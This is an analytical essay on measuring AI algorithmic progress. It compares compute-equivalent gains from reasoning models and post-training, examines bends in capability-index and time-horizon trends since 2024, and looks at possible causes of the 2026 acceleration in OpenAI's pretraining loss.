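The gains from pre-training and reasoning training are not independent, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes small models pre-trained with between 6.5 × 10¹⁶ and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and then fine-tuned on worked solutions to puzzles. At any model size, more pre-training led to better results after fine-tuning. Progress in pre-training thus gives reasoning training a better starting point, and a forecast that only adds the two gains would miss this.

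### Earlier gains from post-training

If reasoning models continue an earlier series of advances, it is probably that of post-training techniques. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the 2023 survey that defined the compute-equivalent gain for such techniques, estimated gains from published results. Most were above 5x and some above 20x, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The table gives examples.

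| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per use, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20x on factual and mathematical questions, none on translation | 1x |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | About 9x on school mathematics problems | Up to 10x |
| Checking each step when training a model to rate solutions | About 8x over checking only final answers | 1x |
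| Writing 100 solutions and choosing the best with a second model | Over 26x on school mathematics problems | 200x |
| Running a model as an agent that searches through possible programs | Over 10x on a coding test | About 80x |

Ho and Berg consider the 10x gain from reasoning training comparable to the gains from many earlier post-training techniques, but they think reasoning training applies more widely. It also builds on one of those techniques, step-by-step answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ordinary model in their comparison, already wrote out some reasoning before answering, so the measured gain comes on top of what that technique had provided.

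The older figures are not very reliable. The 9x for step-by-step prompting comes from PaLM, where prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. But the larger PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so the comparison understated the benefit of scaling. Using data on newer models, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from prompting. For another technique, a fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, but this may only mean that extra pre-training does little for that test. Researchers also tend to publish results from the tests on which their method does best.

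We also can't multiply the gains to get a total, because techniques that help with the same task probably overlap. Davidson and colleagues left the rate of improvement over time to future research. Their survey suggests that a 10x gain isn't unusual, but it doesn't provide a post-training trend to compare reasoning models with.

### Barnett's case for continuity

The best-known statement that reasoning models are more of the same comes from *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay by Matthew Barnett (2025) for Epoch AI. Barnett wrote that they "should likely be interpreted as continuous with prior innovations", but he meant only that earlier innovations had not greatly changed how AI companies divide their compute between developing models and serving users.

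Barnett was replying to an argument by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, who later developed it in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Ord saw two ways the division might change. If models improve mainly by thinking longer for each user, companies will spend much more on inference, the computation a trained model performs each time it is used. If companies instead use reasoning models to write training data for the next generation, they will do most of the extra computation internally.

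Barnett expected these two effects to roughly cancel out. Developers could already trade off training compute against inference compute, for example by training a smaller model for longer or having a model search through many possible answers. His colleague Ege Erdil had argued that a company facing such choices should spend similar amounts on development and on serving users. Barnett saw no strong evidence that reasoning models would be different, but called his guess speculative.

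Even if Barnett was right, a forecaster couldn't infer from this whether progress had sped up, because a technique could raise efficiency 10-fold or 1,000-fold without changing how spending is divided. Barnett himself called the success of reinforcement learning in language models a critical discovery and expected a huge leap in AI mathematics.

He also claimed more broadly that reasoning models are perhaps best understood as part of a long trend in which AI gradually takes on new tasks. He supported this by pointing to abilities that AI still lacked, such as long-term memory, but gave no measurement of the pace. The essay therefore only weakly supports extrapolating the old halving time.

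### Paying again at every use

The formula for the compute-equivalent gain has no term for inference. Ho and Berg acknowledged this problem, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. They estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain were 10x, each would contribute about 3.2x, and the training part would equal only 14 months of progress at the older trend.

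In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord (2025) reanalyzed the same data and attributed a smaller share of the improvement to training. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it generated, drew a line through them, and measured how far below the line Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. That distance is the improvement at equal output length, and the rest of the improvement comes from generating more tokens.

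| Test | Improvement at equal length | Improvement from writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The difference arises mainly because Ho and Berg credited training with the whole gain of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, although part of that gain came from longer answers. The units also differ, because Ho and Berg split a ratio of compute and Ord splits percentage points. A straight line can't hold for scores near 0% or 100%, which affects Mock AIME most, but Ord reports that training gets the smaller share with any reasonable S-shaped curve.

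Neither split fully separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning. According to Barnett, models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to think for longer. Reinforcement learning trained models to use the extra tokens well, so much of the improvement requires both. The share credited to each therefore depends on which is added first, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's split for image classifiers. Ord accepts that the training made the longer reasoning possible, but stresses that users have to pay for that reasoning every time.

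On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) cites two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. At that rate, 30 times more inference is equivalent to about 10 times more training (30^(2/3)), which matches Ho and Berg's central estimate of the gain. The match is partly luck, because the rate comes from other systems and methods. Even so, a measured gain of 10x could include little or no saving once the extra inference is counted.

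In a discussion under *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a reader objected that an estimate of recent progress was too high, partly because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The reply was that this is like objecting that later models are more likely to be transformers, which is simply what algorithmic progress looks like. The reply also acknowledged that reasoning models may be exchanging inference compute for training compute, an exchange that played no part in the transformer's measured gain.

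Whether the difference matters depends on the forecast. A forecast of when an AI system will first solve a certain problem should count most of the gain, since 30 times the usual cost of an answer is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model. The extra inference matters much more when forecasting when AI will be cheap enough for millions of people to use on that problem all day.

### Whether the extra cost lasts

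In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain replied that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, but its price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold. At 5- to 10-fold a year, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about 18 to 25 months.

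This weakens the claim that reasoning will stay expensive, but it doesn't change the compute-equivalent gain of the first reasoning models. Cheaper chips and more efficient software also reduce the cost of ordinary models, so part of the cost gap may persist. Denain adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the drop in cost, because distilled models do especially well on them.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that rising token use can be misleading because it may only reflect larger tasks. A model that completes a week-long programming project will write more than one that fixes a single bug, just as a person would take longer. Greenblatt proposes dividing the AI's cost by the cost of paying a person for the same task. If this ratio stays constant as the tasks grow, the improvement doesn't bring AI closer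 to being too expensive to use. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though he illustrates the argument with invented data.

His argument applies better to later progress than to the original 10x. Ho and Berg gave both models the same questions, so the extra tokens did not come from larger tasks.

### A small training stage that could grow quickly

The training part of the gain also took little compute, because reasoning training started at a very small scale. Josh You of Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or around $1 million. That is about 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, but that model was first trained on reasoning generated by R1, so the figure leaves out much of what it took to discover the method.

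OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. If reasoning training made up 1% of o1's total, as in Ord's example, this increase raised total training compute by only about 9%. An analyst who looks only at the total would attribute most of the resulting improvement to better algorithms, although some of it came from the tenfold increase in reasoning training. Once this reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold, and the analyst would no longer make this mistake. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025.

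Reinforcement learning was also less effective than longer thinking for the same proportional increase in compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Denain considers the evidence thin because the slopes are read from a few points, and notes that a better training method can more than double the slope. The 10,000x figure therefore describes early methods and isn't a general rule.

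### Equal size against equal compute

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scale or Reason?*, although with much smaller models. They had one large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained student models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on either the plain answers or the answers with reasoning, and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

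The reasoning students outscored ordinary students of the same size in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning student with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4%, compared with 53.6% for an ordinary student with 14 billion. But the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times longer, so both training and use took more compute.

When Boizard and colleagues compared student models at equal compute, ordinary training usually did better than reasoning training. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter student matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student while using a fifth as much training compute. Reasoning students became competitive on open-ended tasks, mainly at 7 billion parameters and above. The gap in training efficiency narrowed as the models grew, which suggests that the gain from reasoning depends on scale, as the transformer's does.

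The training compute in this comparison includes only fine-tuning, not the pre-training of the students' base models. Pre-training a model with 14 billion parameters takes about 4.7 times as much compute as pre-training one with 3 billion on the same text. By Ho and Berg's method, the result on open-ended mathematics would therefore count as a gain of nearly 5x for reasoning, even though ordinary training generally looks better when only fine-tuning is counted. The fine-tuning comparison is the relevant one for a company that already has base models of every size, but a forecast of total training compute has to include pre-training.

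These results don't show how frontier reasoning models compare with larger ordinary ones. The student models learned by copying a teacher's reasoning instead of through their own reinforcement learning, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. Reasoning looked least efficient on multiple-choice questions, yet o1's 9x gain came from a multiple-choice test, so the pattern in small models may not hold for large ones.

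The experiment also suggests that a reasoning gain can be narrow. When Boizard and colleagues trained students only on mathematical reasoning, the smallest scored 23.6 points lower on general open-ended questions than its ordinary counterpart. At 14 billion parameters, the gap was only 1.6 points. A single compute-equivalent gain for "reasoning" hides such differences between tasks and model sizes.

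## The faster rise in capability scores since 2024

The older perplexity series can't show whether reasoning models changed the pace of progress. Single benchmarks can't either, because most go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which makes a longer series possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains how the index works and uses it to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

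### One scale for 38 benchmarks

The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

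The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which implies a WinoGrande score of about 83%, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one original unit equal to about 24 points.

The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so whether the trend is straight or bends depends only on the scores. The formula behind the eight-month halving time, by contrast, assumed steady progress. In the 2025 data, the best available model improved by about 0.55 units, or 13 points, a year.

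A single number can't describe a model fully. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

### From capability to compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b.

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Models of different sizes in one family share a training recipe, so comparing them gives k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

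e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

That is a halving time of under five months. The result is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and the LSTM experiments give reason to doubt this.

Anson Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI newsletter on software progress, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The highest well-known figure is in the title of Aaron Scher's 2025 essay, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, though Epoch AI lists Scher's median estimate as 16x and his overall guess as 20x. The figure of about 60x is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

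| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models on the ECI | 6x | 1x to 50x | 4.6 months |
| Models with the best algorithms on the ECI | 9x | 3x to 40x | 3.8 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | 3.6 months |
| Scher's overall guess | 20x | 2x to 200x | 2.8 months |
| Catch-up headline figure | 60x | – | 2.0 months |

The estimates differ partly because they follow different models. The first two rows use the same data, but the second follows the models with the highest b at each date, even if they are small. A catch-up estimate favors small models even more, because it follows the model that matches an existing capability level with the least compute. Distillation makes such matching much easier, and the sixfold estimate is meant to exclude it. Catch-up rates also come from lines fitted to a handful of models,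 and at one capability threshold this method gave 30,000x a year.

Ho's guess is higher than the sixfold estimate partly because he tries to include progress in post-training, for which there is little public data on compute. His guess of 10x a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to believe because the two designs look fairly similar. In an experiment with small models, Patel and Han found a gain of only about 15x over six years.

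The 60x figure is therefore mainly relevant to how soon a smaller developer can match today's best model. A forecaster who applies it to the next frontier model assumes that the resources needed to reach a new capability level fall as fast as those needed to copy an old one.

### A bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested whether the frontier (the best score so far at each date) had followed one straight line. The data cover 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but only 17 of them set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

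AIC and BIC are standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, and lower values are better. The two-segment fit had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the single line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch AI refitted both trends to 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the two-segment fit had a lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and a lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3x to 3.1x.

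This is decent evidence of a break in the trend, but it is weaker than it looks because the penalties count the break date as only one extra parameter, even though the search covered thousands of dates. Ho, Denain and colleagues ran a similar search on simulated data with no acceleration and still detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they also found a break in spring 2024. The slope rose 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling they had required to call it an acceleration.

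The estimated break also seems early if reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and a few weeks after the end of its 90% interval, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The estimate is probably early because the two line segments in the fit had to meet. If reasoning models brought both a jump in scores and a steeper slope, the steeper segment would have to start early to reach the higher scores.

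Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It compared this fit with seven other curves, including a single line and several kinds of smooth acceleration. It tested each curve by fitting it to earlier data and predicting the next six months of results, repeating this as the data grew. The separate lines predicted best overall on three of the four measures: an index of mathematics tests, METR's measure of task length, and the ECI. A single line predicted best on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

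The three measures that rose faster consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are checkable tasks that suit reasoning training. Some of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, so the data don't establish that the change was sudden.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that capability scores rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models is about 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, which supports the idea that a fit without a jump would place the break too early.

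On these numbers, the arrival of reasoning models brought both a one-time jump in scores and a steeper slope. The steeper slope matters more for a forecast because after two years it has added about 16 points, compared with 4.7 from the jump. The older slope of 6 may be too low, though, because the line for ordinary models starts with GPT-4, which was itself a large advance. The ImageNet series that started with AlexNet has the same problem.

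The sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress is an average over the periods before and after this break. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year on average, about 0.30 from better algorithms and data and 0.25 from growth in training compute. If compute contributed 0.25 throughout, algorithms contributed about 0.10 units a year before the break and 0.44 after it. With k at 0.168, that is algorithmic progress of 1.8x a year before and 13x after. Both figures are very rough, and the second includes gains from longer reasoning, which users pay for. Still, a sixfold average could easily be too high for the period before the break and too low for the period after it.

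### The length of tasks that models can do

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person an hour. METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update of the measure, horizons grew about 3x a year before 2024 (doubling about every 7.6 months) and now grow about 10x a year (doubling about every 3.6 months).

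Epoch AI dates the acceleration in this series to October 2024, closer to the first reasoning models, but estimates a speed-up of only 40%. The series' agreement with the ECI provides only limited support, because both follow many of the same models on similar tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a model's ECI capability predicts its horizon well. Their formula converts the ECI slopes before and after the 2024 break into horizon doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months.

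Performance on real work may be rising more slowly than benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The faster rise in benchmark scores may therefore be real but still exaggerate how much faster useful ability is growing.

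*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. The steeper slope would last only while reinforcement learning can keep growing quickly from its small start.

### Separate bends at OpenAI and Anthropic

The record-setting models come from several companies, and the 2024 speed-up may have occurred at only one of them. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) split the index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's best scores kept rising at their earlier rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled. Two companies therefore each sped up once, about a year apart, rather than the industry's frontier speeding up twice to four times its original pace.

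Epoch AI's September data allow a rough check. OpenAI's best score rose by 2.9 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

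Anthropic's speed-up depends heavily on that last model. If the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the later rate falls to 16 points a year. The 2025 speed-up is therefore much less certain in the public scores than the 2024 one.

Anthropic's speedup is also hard to see in the industry's frontier scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the straight line through reasoning models since September 2024 gives 162.0 for its release date. Up to that release, the frontier had followed one line for 21 months, including the months when Anthropic sped up.

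### Whether AI research assistance caused the second bend

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses much better data about the company, including results for unreleased models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5x to 2.8x, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

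METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

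In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) accepts METR's conclusion and works out how much AI must be helping. If training compute and algorithms each normally contribute half of capability progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

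Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, which means the speed-up in research work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses 2x to 3x for algorithms, which gives 4x to 9x for research work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x.

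The calculation shows what else would have to be true if AI help caused the speed-up. Because it assumes that cause, it isn't evidence for it. The staff reports are separate evidence, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI and got the same benefit later. OpenAI's slope changed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause, so a doubling evidently doesn't require them. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this explanation out. A company could move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster.

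The timing is a problem for this explanation too. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its slope changed. The delay between the two would have to come from the time Anthropic took to scale up reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't see. A late start on reinforcement learning at Anthropic also can't explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026.

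dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data quite well. METR had rejected a jump alone. This combination would leave less of a lasting speed-up for AI help to explain. dprkay also lists other possible causes, including hiring, and points out that developers and benchmark designers react to each other, which could affect the shape of any trend in the index.

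Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI help has become important but thinks part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning yielding more progress for the same effort. If AI help is the cause, better models could speed research up further, but a one-time benefit from reinforcement learning would fade as the method matured. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Largely on that basis, they now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers.

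The public evidence isn't enough to determine what caused the faster rise. METR saw far more evidence than its critics did, so its guess deserves considerable weight, but even METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

### How pooling companies moves and blurs a break

Suppose two companies' scores both start at zero. Company A's scores rise by 8 points a year until the end of year 2, then by 16 points a year. Company B's rise by 10 points a year until the middle of year 4, then by 20.

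Company B leads at first, so the frontier rises by 10 points a year. Company A overtakes it eight months after A's break, and the frontier's slope rises to 16 points a year. Company B breaks at 3.5 years, but it is 5 points behind by then and takes another 15 months to regain the lead. The frontier's slope then rises to 20. Each company's slope doubles at its break, but the frontier's slope rises by only 60% and then 25%, and both increases come months after the breaks that caused them.

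The average of the companies' scores speeds up on the same dates as the individual companies, but by less each time. It rises by 9 points a year, then 13, then 18. With a dozen companies and noisy scores, the average would look like a smooth curve, and a two-segment fit would probably place its single break at a date when no company changed pace.

This may also help explain why METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4x, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the pooled baseline includes most of OpenAI's faster growth, which makes any later speed-up look smaller.

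The perplexity data from 2012 to 2023 pool far more developers, who switched from LSTMs to transformers at different times. Suppose the switch gave each developer a one-time 7.2x gain, and the switches were spread evenly over three years. The average would then show 2.8 extra halvings of compute needs spread over those years, or almost one a year, rather than a jump. If other progress halved compute needs every 10.8 months, the halving time would fall to 5.8 months during the transition and then return to 10.8.

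A sudden, lasting gain at each developer would thus look like a temporary change of slope in the pooled series. The lack of strong evidence for a drastic speedup around 2017 doesn't rule out such gains, and separate series for individual developers would be a better test.

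## The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of this kind for 13 of its own models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out set of code from its codebase. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the measurements as a first step toward his proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare the loss of their base models and use it to set shared safety standards. Base models have finished pre-training but have had no reinforcement learning or other post-training.

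The eight-month halving time for 2012 to 2023 was also estimated from loss. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up in that period, but OpenAI's loss series has an obvious bend in early 2026.

### A plateau and then a steep fall

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the later model 47%. These losses are far below those in the older studies, partly because code is easier to predict than prose.

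Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two line segments to OpenAI's pretraining losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

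Loss fell unevenly during the slow segment. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered it by 0.08, which is more than three and a half years' worth at 0.022 a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The sevenfold ratio therefore compares 2026 with a period when loss was mostly flat. Loss fell only about twice as fast in 2026 as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart.

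GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, is an exception to the plateau. Its loss was similar to GPT-5.5's, though OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more than a year later. A chart of the lowest loss so far would therefore drop in early 2025, stay flat for over a year, and drop again only when a model beat GPT-4.5. The ECI trend follows the best score to date, while METR's fit uses the released models whether or not they set a record. Applying the ECI's rule to OpenAI's losses could easily put the break at a different date.

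### What the bend implies about effective compute

A fall in loss is not yet a measure of algorithmic progress, because it combines better algorithms, better data and larger training runs. In the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−β), with C as effective compute,

yearly fall in loss = β × g × (L − E),

where g is the growth rate of effective compute, measured as the yearly change in its natural logarithm. As a model approaches the irreducible loss E, the same growth in effective compute produces a smaller fall. A straight line on the chart therefore already requires faster and faster growth, and a sevenfold steeper line requires growth to speed up at least sevenfold on this logarithmic scale.

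Nobody knows E for OpenAI's code, and the estimated growth in effective compute depends heavily on it. This illustration uses a loss of 0.9 and the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers. If E is zero, effective compute grew about 1.3x a year before the break and 6x a year after it. If E is 0.5, it grew 1.8x a year before the break and 66x a year after it.

On either assumption, the rate before the break looks too low, so it needs explaining as well as the faster rate after it. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms alone contributed about 2.7x a year, and effective compute also includes the growth in training compute.

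Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show, for example, whether GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5 with a much smaller training run, which would be a gain in efficiency, or with one of similar size. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, suspects that efficiency explains much of the faster fall, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute better. The published losses alone can't show whether this is right.

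### Ways the measurement could mislead

OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. A larger vocabulary puts more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If the average token became 5% longer, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, hiding two years of progress at 0.022 a year. An uncorrected switch would exaggerate the break by making the trend in 2024 and 2025 look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce the fall during 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

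The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord, who reanalyzed the gains from reasoning models, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but doubtful.

The test consists of code, so part of the fall could come from what OpenAI trains its models on. Raschka gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pre-training. A company that raised this amount in 2026 would see its loss fall more on its own codebase than on Wikipedia articles. This would count as algorithmic progress, but the fall on code would be weak evidence of how fast loss fell on other text.

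Release dates can distort the slope too. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, and each has a loss 0.04 below the last, a steady fall of 0.08 a year. If it holds back the first three and releases all four at two-month intervals, ending on the day it finishes the fourth, loss appears to fall by 0.12 in six months, or 0.24 a year. The apparent rate triples although the research has not sped up. A company can also make progress look slower than it was by spreading out the release of models that it finished close together.

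OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, plotted by its evaluation date. Its release date would place it later on the chart. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left this model out of their fit, so it did not contribute to the sevenfold figure.

### Two years of research arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that publicly known events largely explain the bend. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model with the code name Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training during the two years before that, which gw regards as common knowledge.

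On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pre-training and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. It also had much more computing hardware than its recent training runs had used, so it could follow up with several larger runs in quick succession. gw guesses that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, or from an internal model with the same pre-training. By outside estimates, a very large training run takes three to four months, so there was enough time for these runs, especially if they overlapped.

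gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. I think that is a fair description of its status. It needs no new invention and no change in the speed of research, and it explains the plateau as well as the fall. GPT-4.5 complicates the story, since OpenAI evidently did manage one larger pre-training run in those two years. But the models that followed it went back to a higher loss, so the gain from that run did not carry over into the main series until 2026.

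Once a company has used up a backlog of this kind, loss goes back to falling at whatever rate new research and hardware allow. The backlog therefore produces a level shift, which looks like a change of slope because OpenAI released the gains over several models in a row instead of all at once. A lasting change of rate, for instance because AI systems now do much of the research, would keep loss falling quickly after the backlog was gone.

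overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the model at 0.76, the loss would reach the middle of that range in about five months if it fell by 0.156 a year. It would take about a year and a half at the average rate since 2022, which is roughly 0.045 a year based on METR's two slopes together. The average is a more sensible starting point than either segment alone because it spreads the gains from delayed research over the years when people did the research, though it isn't a precise prediction of what follows a backlog.

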